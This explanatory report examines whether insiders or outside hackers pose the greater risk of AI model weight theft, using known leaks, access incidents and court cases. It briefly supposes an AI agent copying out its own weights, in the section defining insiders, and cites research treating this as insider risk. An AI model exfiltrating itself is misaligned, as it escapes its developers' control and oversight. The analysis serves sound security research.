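# Insiders or hackers: why public evidence cannot settle which poses the greater risk of AI model weight theft

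## Insiders, outside hackers and the steps from a theft to a public case

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. To produce them, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the numbers until the output is useful. The weights are stored in files, which total terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model. Security specialists disagree about who is most likely to steal the weights. Some worry mainly about people the company has given access, and others about outside hackers, especially those working for states.

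### Why anyone would steal weights

Stealing a model's weights spares a thief the cost of training and most of the research behind it. The US research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security later work builds on, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), though they might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

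A thief also escapes the developer's control, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company can monitor what customers ask of its model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run it unmonitored on their own machines and remove the refusals with further training. Nevo thought a stolen model might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but he worried more about someone using it to do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

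According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a weight file gives its holder a working model at once, while a stolen training technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can remain useful for several generations of models.

Distillation involves sending a model large numbers of questions, often through its ordinary public interface, and training a second model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the original's abilities, but the original's weights never leave the company. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors (methods of getting at a model) because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. That makes sense for a defender, but it is a problem when comparing insiders with hackers. Distillation may require only a customer account, so a tally that includes it counts thefts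 by outsiders in which nobody took any weights.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access the organisation gave them. An outside intrusion is a theft by someone who was given no access and gains it through technical means or deception. A mixed case combines the two, as when an employee takes money to let hackers in. The route of a theft can be insider, outside or mixed.

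Official definitions of "insider" vary. According to Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), the UK government's authority on personnel security long reserved the word for people who exploit, or mean to exploit, their legitimate access. In 2023 it extended the word to anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer point out that this makes everyone an insider, so the dangerous few need a new name, "insider threats". A former employee whose old account still works clearly fits the 2023 definition, but fits the earlier one only if it is read loosely.

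The boundary blurs in several ordinary situations:

- A hacker tricks an employee out of a password and logs in with it. The logs show the employee's account, but the company never gave the hacker access, so this is an outside intrusion.
- An employee takes a bribe. If they copy the weights themselves they are an insider; if they open the door to a hacking team, the case is mixed.
- A contractor who maintains the servers copies the weights. This is an insider theft by the definition above, though RAND lists vendors with access to information under supply chain attacks.
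- A state's agent gets a job under a false identity. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe North Korean operatives who obtained US technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. The company gave the access, and gave it because of a deception. Both definitions fit, and "mixed" is probably the least misleading label.
- An AI agent, meaning a model with permission to act on the company's systems, sends out a copy of its own weights. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies US government definitions of insider risk to this case, and Martin and Mercer reach the same place by replacing "person" with "entity". A definition limited to persons leaves such a theft without a route unless a human directed it.

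These cases may be the ones that matter most. Martin and Mercer hold that the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outside actor, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise treats insiders and nation-states as overlapping categories once intelligence services recruit company staff. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a real campaign typically chains several methods together. Whoever classifies the theft therefore has to decide which method to classify it by.

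### How the coding rule can pick the winner

Suppose investigators knew everything about ten hypothetical thefts. Insiders acted alone in three, outsiders broke in in four, and an outside group directed an employee in the other three. Insiders account for six of the ten thefts if the last group is counted as insider cases, but only three if it is counted as outside cases. The totals depend on this choice in any set of thefts that includes such mixed cases.

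| Rule for mixed cases | Insider | Outside | Mixed | Which route leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any insider involvement makes it an insider case | 6 | 4 | – | Insider |
| Whoever directed the theft determines the route | 3 | 7 | – | Outside |
| Mixed cases form their own category | 3 | 4 | 3 | Outside, by one |
| Each mixed case counts half to either side | 4.5 | 5.5 | – | Outside, by one |

Some thefts involve both an insider and an outside hacker, and the rule for counting these mixed cases can decide which group comes out ahead. If the mixed cases outnumber the difference between purely insider thefts and purely outside intrusions, counting them as insider thefts puts insiders ahead, while counting them as intrusions puts outsiders ahead. With only a handful of thefts on record, a single case involving a bribed employee could be enough to make the result depend on the counting rule.

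Each rule has a sensible use. A company deciding whom to vet wants to know about every theft that involved its staff, while a government deciding whom to sanction wants to know who gave the orders. Published reports lean toward different rules. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes staff who collaborate with foreign governments or criminal groups under insider threats and discusses outside hackers separately. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the methods an attacker could use.

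RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and puts "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" together in the middle one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the earlier study's explanation that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. This grouping is reasonable for planning a security budget, but a tally of thefts by RAND class could not show whether syndicates or insiders had committed more of them.

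### From a theft to a public case

Nobody has a complete record of thefts to sort into insider and outsider cases. Before a theft can be counted, the thief has to succeed, someone has to detect it, investigators have to identify the route, the company has to report it to an authority or another outside body, someone has to disclose it to the public, and whoever compiles a dataset has to include it. Cases can drop out at every step, and insider cases may drop out at a different rate from intrusions.

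Theft is difficult to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that settle into a network, last for years before discovery. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of SolarWinds, where hackers attributed to Russian foreign intelligence used the software firm's updates to plant backdoors in its customers' systems and had about 14 months of undetected access. Insiders can also go undetected for years. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. An insider who is allowed to read a file may trigger no alarm by reading it. But Nevo said that somebody nearby usually suspects, and that a great deal depends on whether that person speaks up. This evidence doesn't establish whether insiders or outside hackers escape notice more often.

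It can also be hard to tell whether a theft was the work of an insider or an outside hacker. Even for SolarWinds, one of the most closely studied intrusions, Nevo could offer only a best estimate of how the hackers first entered the firm's own network. A hacker who logs in with a stolen password can look like the employee it belongs to. Unlike errors at the other steps, mistaking a hacker for an insider, or the reverse, takes a case away from one category and adds it to the other.

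After detecting an incident, an organisation has to decide whether to tell anyone. Gekker and colleagues write that organisations in the AI field learn the lessons of security incidents in isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all. A company may be able to end an insider case quietly with a dismissal, whereas an intrusion that reached customers' data may be harder to keep private. But intrusions can stay secret too, probably including the most serious ones. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Somebody had detected those attacks, so they were left out of the public record at a later step. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that both sides tend not to want to talk about planted employees.

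Even after a case is disclosed, someone has to collect it. Nevo observed that human intelligence, the recruiting and planting of people, lacks an academic community as strong as cybersecurity's, so researchers identify and discuss fewer cases. Martin and Mercer make a similar point about AI systems that act as insiders. They find it unsurprising that few cases have been identified as insider incidents, because no one is actively looking for them.

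A public case is a theft that is publicly known and has a publicly stated route. Visibility is the probability that a successful theft by a given route becomes a public case with the route correctly stated. A theft must pass all four steps from detection to disclosure to become such a case, so modest differences at each step compound. If 80% of insider thefts and 60% of intrusions got through each step, visibility would be about 41% for insiders and 13% for intrusions, and equal numbers of thefts would produce about three public insider cases for every public intrusion case. If the percentages were swapped, the ratio would be reversed. Correcting the public counts therefore requires knowing both visibilities, or at least their ratio.

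### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Even a complete count would answer only one version of the question, because "the greater risk" may mean any of four things.

A claim that one group poses the greater risk may mean that it makes more attempts. Outside hackers almost certainly do, if only because the category includes amateurs' untargeted attacks on anyone on the internet. But a thousand attempts that each have a 0.1% chance of working yield one expected success, while four insiders who each have a 50% chance yield two. So more attempts are weak evidence of more successes. RAND's feasibility scores for attack methods describe a single operation by the most capable attacker in a given class, and RAND cautions that many attempts raise the chance that one works.

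Expected harm, the probability of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do, depends on where the weights end up. An employee who posts them online gives them to anyone with the hardware to run them. A state that steals them may keep them to itself, but it has the money and staff to use them. It isn't obvious which is worse, and ranking insiders and hackers by expected harm could reverse a ranking by number of thefts.

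Past cases are a weak guide to future risk. Gekker and colleagues expect AI to help attackers find vulnerabilities and run attacks at a larger scale, which would favour outsiders. Companies may cut the number of staff who can read the weights, which would reduce the insider risk, but they may also give AI agents more internal access, which could raise it again.

### The rival views

The case for ranking insiders as the greater risk is that they start with advantages outsiders lack. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, note that outsiders must get past a company's defences, while insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that supports this case. If 50 employees have full access to the weights and each is 98% certain not to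 steal them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That leaves an almost two-thirds chance of a theft. The 98% is an illustration rather than a measured rate, and the calculation assumes that the employees decide independently.

Those who make this case often don't rank insiders above outside hackers. Gekker and colleagues place insiders "among the most significant risks" for weight theft, and Reese and colleagues call them "equally concerning" beside external attackers. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave the clearest ranking, with human intelligence as their top concern. But they were judging the theft of know-how, which can leak in a conversation, unlike terabytes of weights.

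The argument that state hackers pose the greater risk is that they can attack many targets from another country without recruiting anyone. In the SolarWinds attack, they planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations and then chose more than 200 to exploit. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of a kind that might occupy 100 specialists for a year. Much of the material for this view comes from RAND, but RAND does not adopt it, and its experts also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the view some support, noting that some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

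A third position is that nobody can rank the two on the public record. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which leaves very little evidence to compare. RAND warns that an analysis built on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks, and Nevo told Rodriguez that it would be really hard to say how common planted employees are. The public record omits both undisclosed state intrusions and undiscovered spies on the payroll, so it understates how common outside and insider attacks are. Ranking them would require knowing which omission is larger.

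## Known leaks of model weights

A list of confirmed thefts would be the most direct evidence of who steals weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identified no confirmed thefts as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. Alper's October 2026 Reuters article about a congressman's letters to AI companies differs slightly, reporting that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

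Weights that developers meant to keep private or share with only a few people have leaked onto the open internet at least three times. The leaked models were NovelAI's image generator in 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed Miqu, in 2024.

### How "none" and "few" can both be right

Part of the gap may come from loose wording. A journalist who writes of "few" known cases may mean a handful, or may be cautiously saying there are hardly any, and Alper gives no example.

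The more important difference is between theft and leakage. Bengio and colleagues write that closed weights can get out either way, but their finding of no confirmed cases covers only theft. A researcher who receives the files with the developer's permission and then posts them has leaked them but, on most readings, hasn't stolen them. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks probably don't count as thefts for that reason. Alper's reference to malicious actors would probably exclude them too, since nobody has shown that either leaker meant harm. Alper's definition is wider in another respect, because it describes weights as the exact parameters and the code that make a model work, so stealing only the code might count as weight theft.

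The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with "none", because the usual account is that hackers broke in and took the files. Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they left it out. They may have done so because nobody has confirmed that account, or because their subject is general-purpose AI and a small company's image generator falls outside it.

The two statements were also made ten months apart, and a theft could have come to light in between. None appears to have done so, and public reports from later in 2026 don't seem to change this. Several incidents in 2026 sound like weight theft but involved something else. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, covers two of them. "Model theft" in the headline refers to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to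 extract the abilities of its model Claude. This is distillation, which does not take the weights themselves. The "source code leak" was Anthropic's accidental release, through a packaging error, of some 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool, Claude Code. Anyone counting thefts by headline could count both incidents, though neither involved weights.

Alper distinguishes distillation from weight theft, reporting numerous cases of distillation by Chinese companies and few of weight theft. A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is also about extraction. It concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, and nobody without clearance can tell whether the annex mentions weights. A government that knew of a theft might well put it there.

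So "no confirmed theft" is best read as referring only to deliberate theft from the companies whose models people worry about most. It does not rule out weights having leaked in other ways.

### NovelAI, 2022

Anlatan, a small US company, runs NovelAI, a subscription story-writing service that added image generation in October 2022. By late November, Anlatan was asking other websites to remove copies of its model.

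The best first-hand evidence is a takedown notice, dated 30 November, that Anlatan sent to the code-hosting site GitHub, which published it (GitHub, 2022). Anlatan complained that a user's repository (a shared folder of code) linked to downloads of its leaked software and contained a copy of part of its internal infrastructure. The originals were in a private repository that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan added that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code".

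Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists a NovelAI notice from 22 November in its archive *takedown-notices* (2022). An anonymous post on the site, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces what purports to be an earlier complaint to Google about leaked checkpoint files (saved copies of a model's weights). A commenter on the same page disputes that Anlatan had sent the recipient any such notice and warns against trusting throwaway accounts, so the GitHub notice is the better evidence that the model itself leaked.

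Anlatan's notice to GitHub named the offending repository and 23 copies that other users had made of it. Bengio and colleagues explain that such takedowns have limited effect. A hosting site can make a model harder for casual users to find, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them or post them elsewhere.

Anlatan's notice does not explain how the files left the company. It states that the person distributing them had no authorisation, but someone else may have taken them. Anlatan could have sent the same notice if an employee had copied the private repository and given it to a stranger. The usual account is that outsiders broke in, which may well be right, but the notice neither supports nor contradicts it. NovelAI is the only one of the three leaks that anyone attributes to hackers.

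### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA at the end of February 2023 but didn't publish the weights. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, Meta gave the complete model to researchers it approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get it.

Within days, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan had posted a torrent, a link that lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. The link spread quickly, and somebody proposed an edit to Meta's own GitHub page asking the company to add it. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

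Meta didn't deny the leak when Vice asked, and it defended its practice of sharing models with researchers. It didn't name a culprit in the statements that Vice and CyberScoop reported. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reasoned that an approved tester had most likely leaked the model, since Meta had intended it only for them. That inference is sensible, but a hacker could have taken the files from an approved researcher's computer, or someone without approval could have obtained a download link. A programmer who goes by shawwn (2023) published a transcript of an interview he gave that week to The Verge, a technology news site. Asked whether he had downloaded LLaMA from 4chan, he said he got it "from Facebook, actually". So the torrent wasn't the only source of the files, though his answer doesn't show whether Meta had approved him.

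If an approved tester did leak the model, this was an insider case, because the definition covers partners as well as employees. It was an unusual one, though, because Meta had given recipients complete copies of the weights, so they had no defences to get past. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients, as it did with the number of employees in Nevo's calculation. If a company sent its weights to 1,000 people and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping them private, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

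### Miqu, 2024

The Mistral leak also surfaced on 4chan, where a model called Miqu appeared with no developer's name attached. The model drew attention for its quality. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most users' tests Miqu matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had openly released, and that on one benchmark it came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4.

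According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, some users thought Mistral had planted the model as a publicity stunt, since the company was known for releasing models without fanfare. Others suspected an employee or a customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter on X, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

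Mensch also played down the loss. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The leaked version was quantised, which means its numbers were stored with fewer digits to make the file smaller, usually with some loss of quality. It also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to watermark individual copies so that a developer could, in principle, identify which recipient leaked a file, though they note that making the marks survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

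The Miqu leak is the only one of the three for which the developer has publicly said how the weights got out. The leaker was an insider by the broad definition, but worked for a customer, not for Mistral. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are evidence about the risk of sending weights to other organisations. They provide very little evidence about whether an AI company's own engineers are likely to steal weights, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about insiders.

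### Access to Claude Mythos, 2026

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected companies and non-profits because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* retells the story, which begins with an attack on somebody else:

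1. A hacking group compromised LiteLLM, a free software tool that many AI companies build on.
2. Another group, Lapsus$, used the compromised tool to break into Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and stole about four terabytes of data.
3. The stolen data reportedly revealed how Anthropic organised its files and named its models.
4. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, who already had some access to the company's services, used this information to guess where Mythos was located online.
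5. The worker got in and then let colleagues in as well.

This case is mixed because the worker needed both the access that came with the job and information that outside hackers had stolen. But nothing in the account suggests that Lapsus$ was after Mythos or directed the worker. Classifying cases by who gave the orders would therefore make this an insider case, as would applying that label to any case that involves an insider.

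This wasn't a theft of weights, however, because the model stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled. The group could only send Mythos requests and read the answers. Anthropic could end that access as soon as it found out, and the group seems to have understood this. Its members reportedly asked for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attracting attention.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suffered a comparable loss a month earlier. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a faulty server that had stopped asking for a login. They stole a key to an AI developer's paid service and ran up about $600,000 of use in three weeks. METR did not notice at first because its own use was normally so heavy and the key had no spending limit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems to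 try to reach frontier models. Both intrusions came from outside, but the thieves again gained only the use of a model, not its weights.

| Case | Who was meant to have access | What got out | Route | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Anlatan only | Weights and code | Usually described as an outside intrusion; unconfirmed | Copies spread on public websites |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, officials and civil society groups | Weights | Probably insider (an approved recipient) | Torrent on 4chan |
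| Miqu, 2024 | A few early-access customers | Weights, in compressed form | Insider (a customer's employee) | File on 4chan, then users' tests |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Selected companies and non-profits | Use of the model only | Mixed | Bloomberg's report |

### Why these leaks came to light

The public usually learns of a theft only if the company detects it and decides to disclose it. The three leaks of weights became public without either step, because someone posted the files where anyone could download them. Strangers were running LLaMA and testing Miqu before either developer had commented. In its notice to GitHub, Anlatan wrote that it had "received information" about the offending repositories, which sounds more like a tip-off than the result of its own monitoring. All three leaks also have a link to 4chan, which in Anlatan's case is the "4chan" in the name of the repository it complained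 about. The Mythos case became public in a different way, but the group's reason for making only simple requests is a detail that would normally come from a member or someone close to one.

A state that stole weights would have good reasons not to publish them. Publication would give every rival the same model and alert the developer, who could then look for the security gap and close it. A competitor that had bought the files from an employee would also want to keep the theft secret, at least to avoid legal action. Thieves who publish are more likely to be hobbyists, activists or people showing off, and they favour models that others can run at home. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap external drive. The repository with NovelAI's model advertised a version for computers with little graphics memory.

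The known cases are thefts that the thieves chose to make public. The missing thieves are disproportionately spies, so we can conclude that the known cases understate hacking only if spies mostly hack. If intelligence services get weights mainly by recruiting staff, the missing cases are mostly insider or mixed ones. Suppose there have been twelve thefts, of which the thieves published three and kept nine secret. The public would see the same three leaks whether hackers or employees had carried out all nine of the others. If one of the three published cases was an intrusion, intrusions could account for between one and ten of the twelve thefts.

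Even when leaked weights are published, the public may not learn the route by which they leaked. If Mensch had said nothing, there would still be only theories about Miqu's origin. Miqu is the only one of the three leaks that clearly meets the strict definition of a public case, which requires a publicly stated route. LLaMA's route is inferred from who had the files, and NovelAI's rests on an account that isn't in the company's notice.

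### How little three cases can show

By the usual accounts, one of the three leaks was an outside intrusion and two were insider cases. Even if those accounts are right and the three are a random sample of all thefts of weights, they can't establish that intrusions make up a third of thefts, because a sample this small is compatible with almost any other figure.

If intrusions made up only 10% of all thefts, the chance of finding exactly one intrusion among three cases would be 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or about 24%. If they made up 80%, the chance would be 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or about 10%. Finding one intrusion in three cases would therefore not be very surprising whether insiders or hackers committed most thefts.

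A 95% confidence interval sets out the range of values that the data don't rule out by the usual standard. For the exact binomial version, the lower end is the value of *p* at which one or more intrusions in three cases would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.8%.

The upper end is the value at which one intrusion or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 90.6%.

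So the interval for the intrusion share runs from about 1% to 91%, which rules out very little beyond the claim that virtually every theft is an intrusion.

The estimate is even less certain because it is unclear how NovelAI's model leaked. If an employee leaked it, none of the three cases would be an intrusion, and the interval for the share of intrusions would run from 0% to about 71%. If the case is left out as unresolved, neither of the remaining two is an intrusion, and the interval runs from 0% to about 84%. A few more leaks wouldn't narrow the range much. Even thirty cases in the original proportion, ten intrusions and twenty insider thefts, would give a range of about 17% to 53%, which still includes an even split.

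## Criminal prosecutions, lawsuits and records of caught spies

Because there are only three leaks of weights to study, it makes sense to look next at court cases about other secrets from AI companies. Court cases have an advantage over leaks because prosecutors have to name the person they accuse and explain how the information left the company, and the defendant can challenge that explanation. The accused in the best-known AI cases were employees, one engineer each at Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. However, none of these cases is publicly known to involve weights, and there are good reasons to expect the defendants to be employees whether or not employees commit most thefts.

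### How an insider case reaches court

An insider case reaches court only if several people in turn decide to pursue it. Someone at the company has to notice that files have been taken or that a colleague is behaving oddly. The company needs logs, emails or camera footage from the relevant months. Its managers and lawyers then choose between dismissing the person, suing them and calling the police. If they call the police, prosecutors have to believe they can prove a crime and be able to bring the defendant to court.

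Court cases probably over-represent companies with decent security. US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, therefore describes Google's guards, cameras, badge readers, logs of file transfers, and the confidentiality agreement that every employee signs. A start-up that let all its staff read everything and kept few logs would struggle to show what an employee had taken, and might also struggle to persuade a court that the information was secret. As a result, the thefts that were easiest to commit may be the least likely to appear in court records.

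An executive deciding whether to report an employee can also foresee that going to court will be unpleasant for the company. At Ding's trial, Google's security staff had to explain to a jury how they had missed his copying, while the defence argued that the secrets weren't worth much. A former US defence official told The Wire China, a business news magazine, that Google's handling of its insider threat had been "horrific".

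When a company does want to act, however, an insider is easier to take to court than a foreign hacker. The company knows the insider's name and home address, has their work laptop and can show which accounts they used. Insiders also often live near the courthouse. For a foreign hacker, the company may have only an internet address that leads to a rented server.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets thousands of chips operate as one supercomputer for training AI models. The indictment and The Wire China's account of the trial give an unusually full picture of how Google found him out:

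1. On 21 May 2022, Ding started uploading confidential files to a personal Google account, and he continued until May 2023. He copied material into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.
2. In June 2022, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded a company of his own in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.
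3. On 2 December 2023, he uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the 66 files contained information about employees, so Google's security team suspected that he meant to leave and poach colleagues.
4. On 8 December, a Google investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he wasn't leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case.
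5. Around 29 December, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his access, went back through its logs and found the earlier uploads.
6. On 5 January 2024, Google referred the case to the FBI, which searched his home the next morning. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and its discovery. Google's main logging system recorded about three trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events. But Ding copied text into the Notes app, which removed the author identifiers and folder names that the tracking software relied on to flag a file. He also gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it to make it look as if Ding was at the office. Google could have compared the badge records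 with the location of his laptop, which was in China, but failed to flag the mismatch.

For three weeks in December 2023, Google treated the Ding case as an internal matter that it had investigated and closed. If the tip had arrived ten days later, Ding would have been in Beijing, and Google might never have searched the old logs. One of the most thorough public accounts of insider theft at an AI company exists because an outsider, whose identity is not public, sent that tip, and because Ding advertised what he knew at an investors' event, so a more discreet employee would have been harder to catch.

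Ding took documentation. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published the day after the January 2026 verdict, describes designs for Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates them and a custom network card. According to The Wire China, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 14,000 pages containing 105 trade secrets. They offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone. The case shows that a trusted engineer may take valuable AI secrets, but his method wouldn't work for weights, because nobody can paste terabytes of numbers into a notes app. A transfer of that size also ought to be easier to spot than a few hundred PDFs.

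The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, while trade-secret theft doesn't (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the theft counts stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

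The reversal affects how researchers would classify Ding's case by route. After the verdict, a researcher might have classified Ding as working for a foreign state, which would make the case mixed, or even an outside one if cases are sorted by who gave the orders. After the reversal in August, the natural label is plain insider. Even the original verdict didn't establish that China had directed him, since the charge requires only that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. But a list compiled from news stories could easily keep the old label. An Indian Express article published after October's arrest at OpenAI still described Ding as convicted of stealing "on behalf of China" and left out the judge's ruling.

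### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI worked out that the device had been there since about 28 September. Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

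The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. KSAT, a Texas broadcaster, reports from the criminal complaint that the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. He left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

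OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many about possible trade secrets. They also say he appears to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox.

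OpenAI found the device within about two days, but prosecutors say the recordings were made on dates throughout September. If they are right, somebody was recording at OpenAI for weeks before anyone found a device, and detection was slower than the two days suggest. The discovery also depended on a physical object that a person could see and pick up. An employee who copies weights may leave only a log entry, which someone then has to pick out from millions of others.

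The official description of the case changed within weeks, when prosecutors warned in an October memo of a possible danger to national security. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports the memo's claims that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country.

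By mid-November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 23 November they filed their claim about the recordings, and the next day a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, nevertheless granted him bail and said there was "no spy story" for the moment, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan's lawyer denies that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. His trial is due to start on 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

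A researcher could classify Alfozan as an insider acting for himself, an insider working for a foreign state, or a man who committed no theft, depending on which of these statements they relied on. For now, the case is best recorded as an alleged insider case, leaving open whether someone outside directed him.

The cases against Ding and Alfozan became public as they did partly because of when the FBI reached them. Both engineers had a flight booked, Ding for the next day and Alfozan for three days later. If they had left first, US prosecutors could still have charged them, but there might have been no trial, and the government might have preferred to keep the investigation quiet.

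### What civil suits add

A company can also sue without having to persuade prosecutors to act. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It accused him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before he resigned, and said that when its staff confronted him, he admitted taking files. The following month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. No court appears to have decided whether Li stole trade secrets.

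xAI also sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had poached staff and encouraged them to bring secrets along. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, this time without leave to amend it, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She held that asking a new recruit about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Her decision has no bearing on whether Li took the files. It does weaken the case for treating him as someone an outside organisation had put up to it, so if xAI's account of the copying is right, he is best classed as an insider.

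Some allegations become public only because the parties are already in a dispute over something else. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over trade secrets for hardware, and OpenAI filed counterclaims in November. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) reports that the counterclaims included an accusation that an unnamed engineer had sent OpenAI's hardware documents to personal accounts before leaving in June and returning to Apple. One of the documents was 76 pages long. Apple denies having used the engineer to obtain confidential information. If Apple had not sued, OpenAI might have had little reason to tell the public about the engineer.

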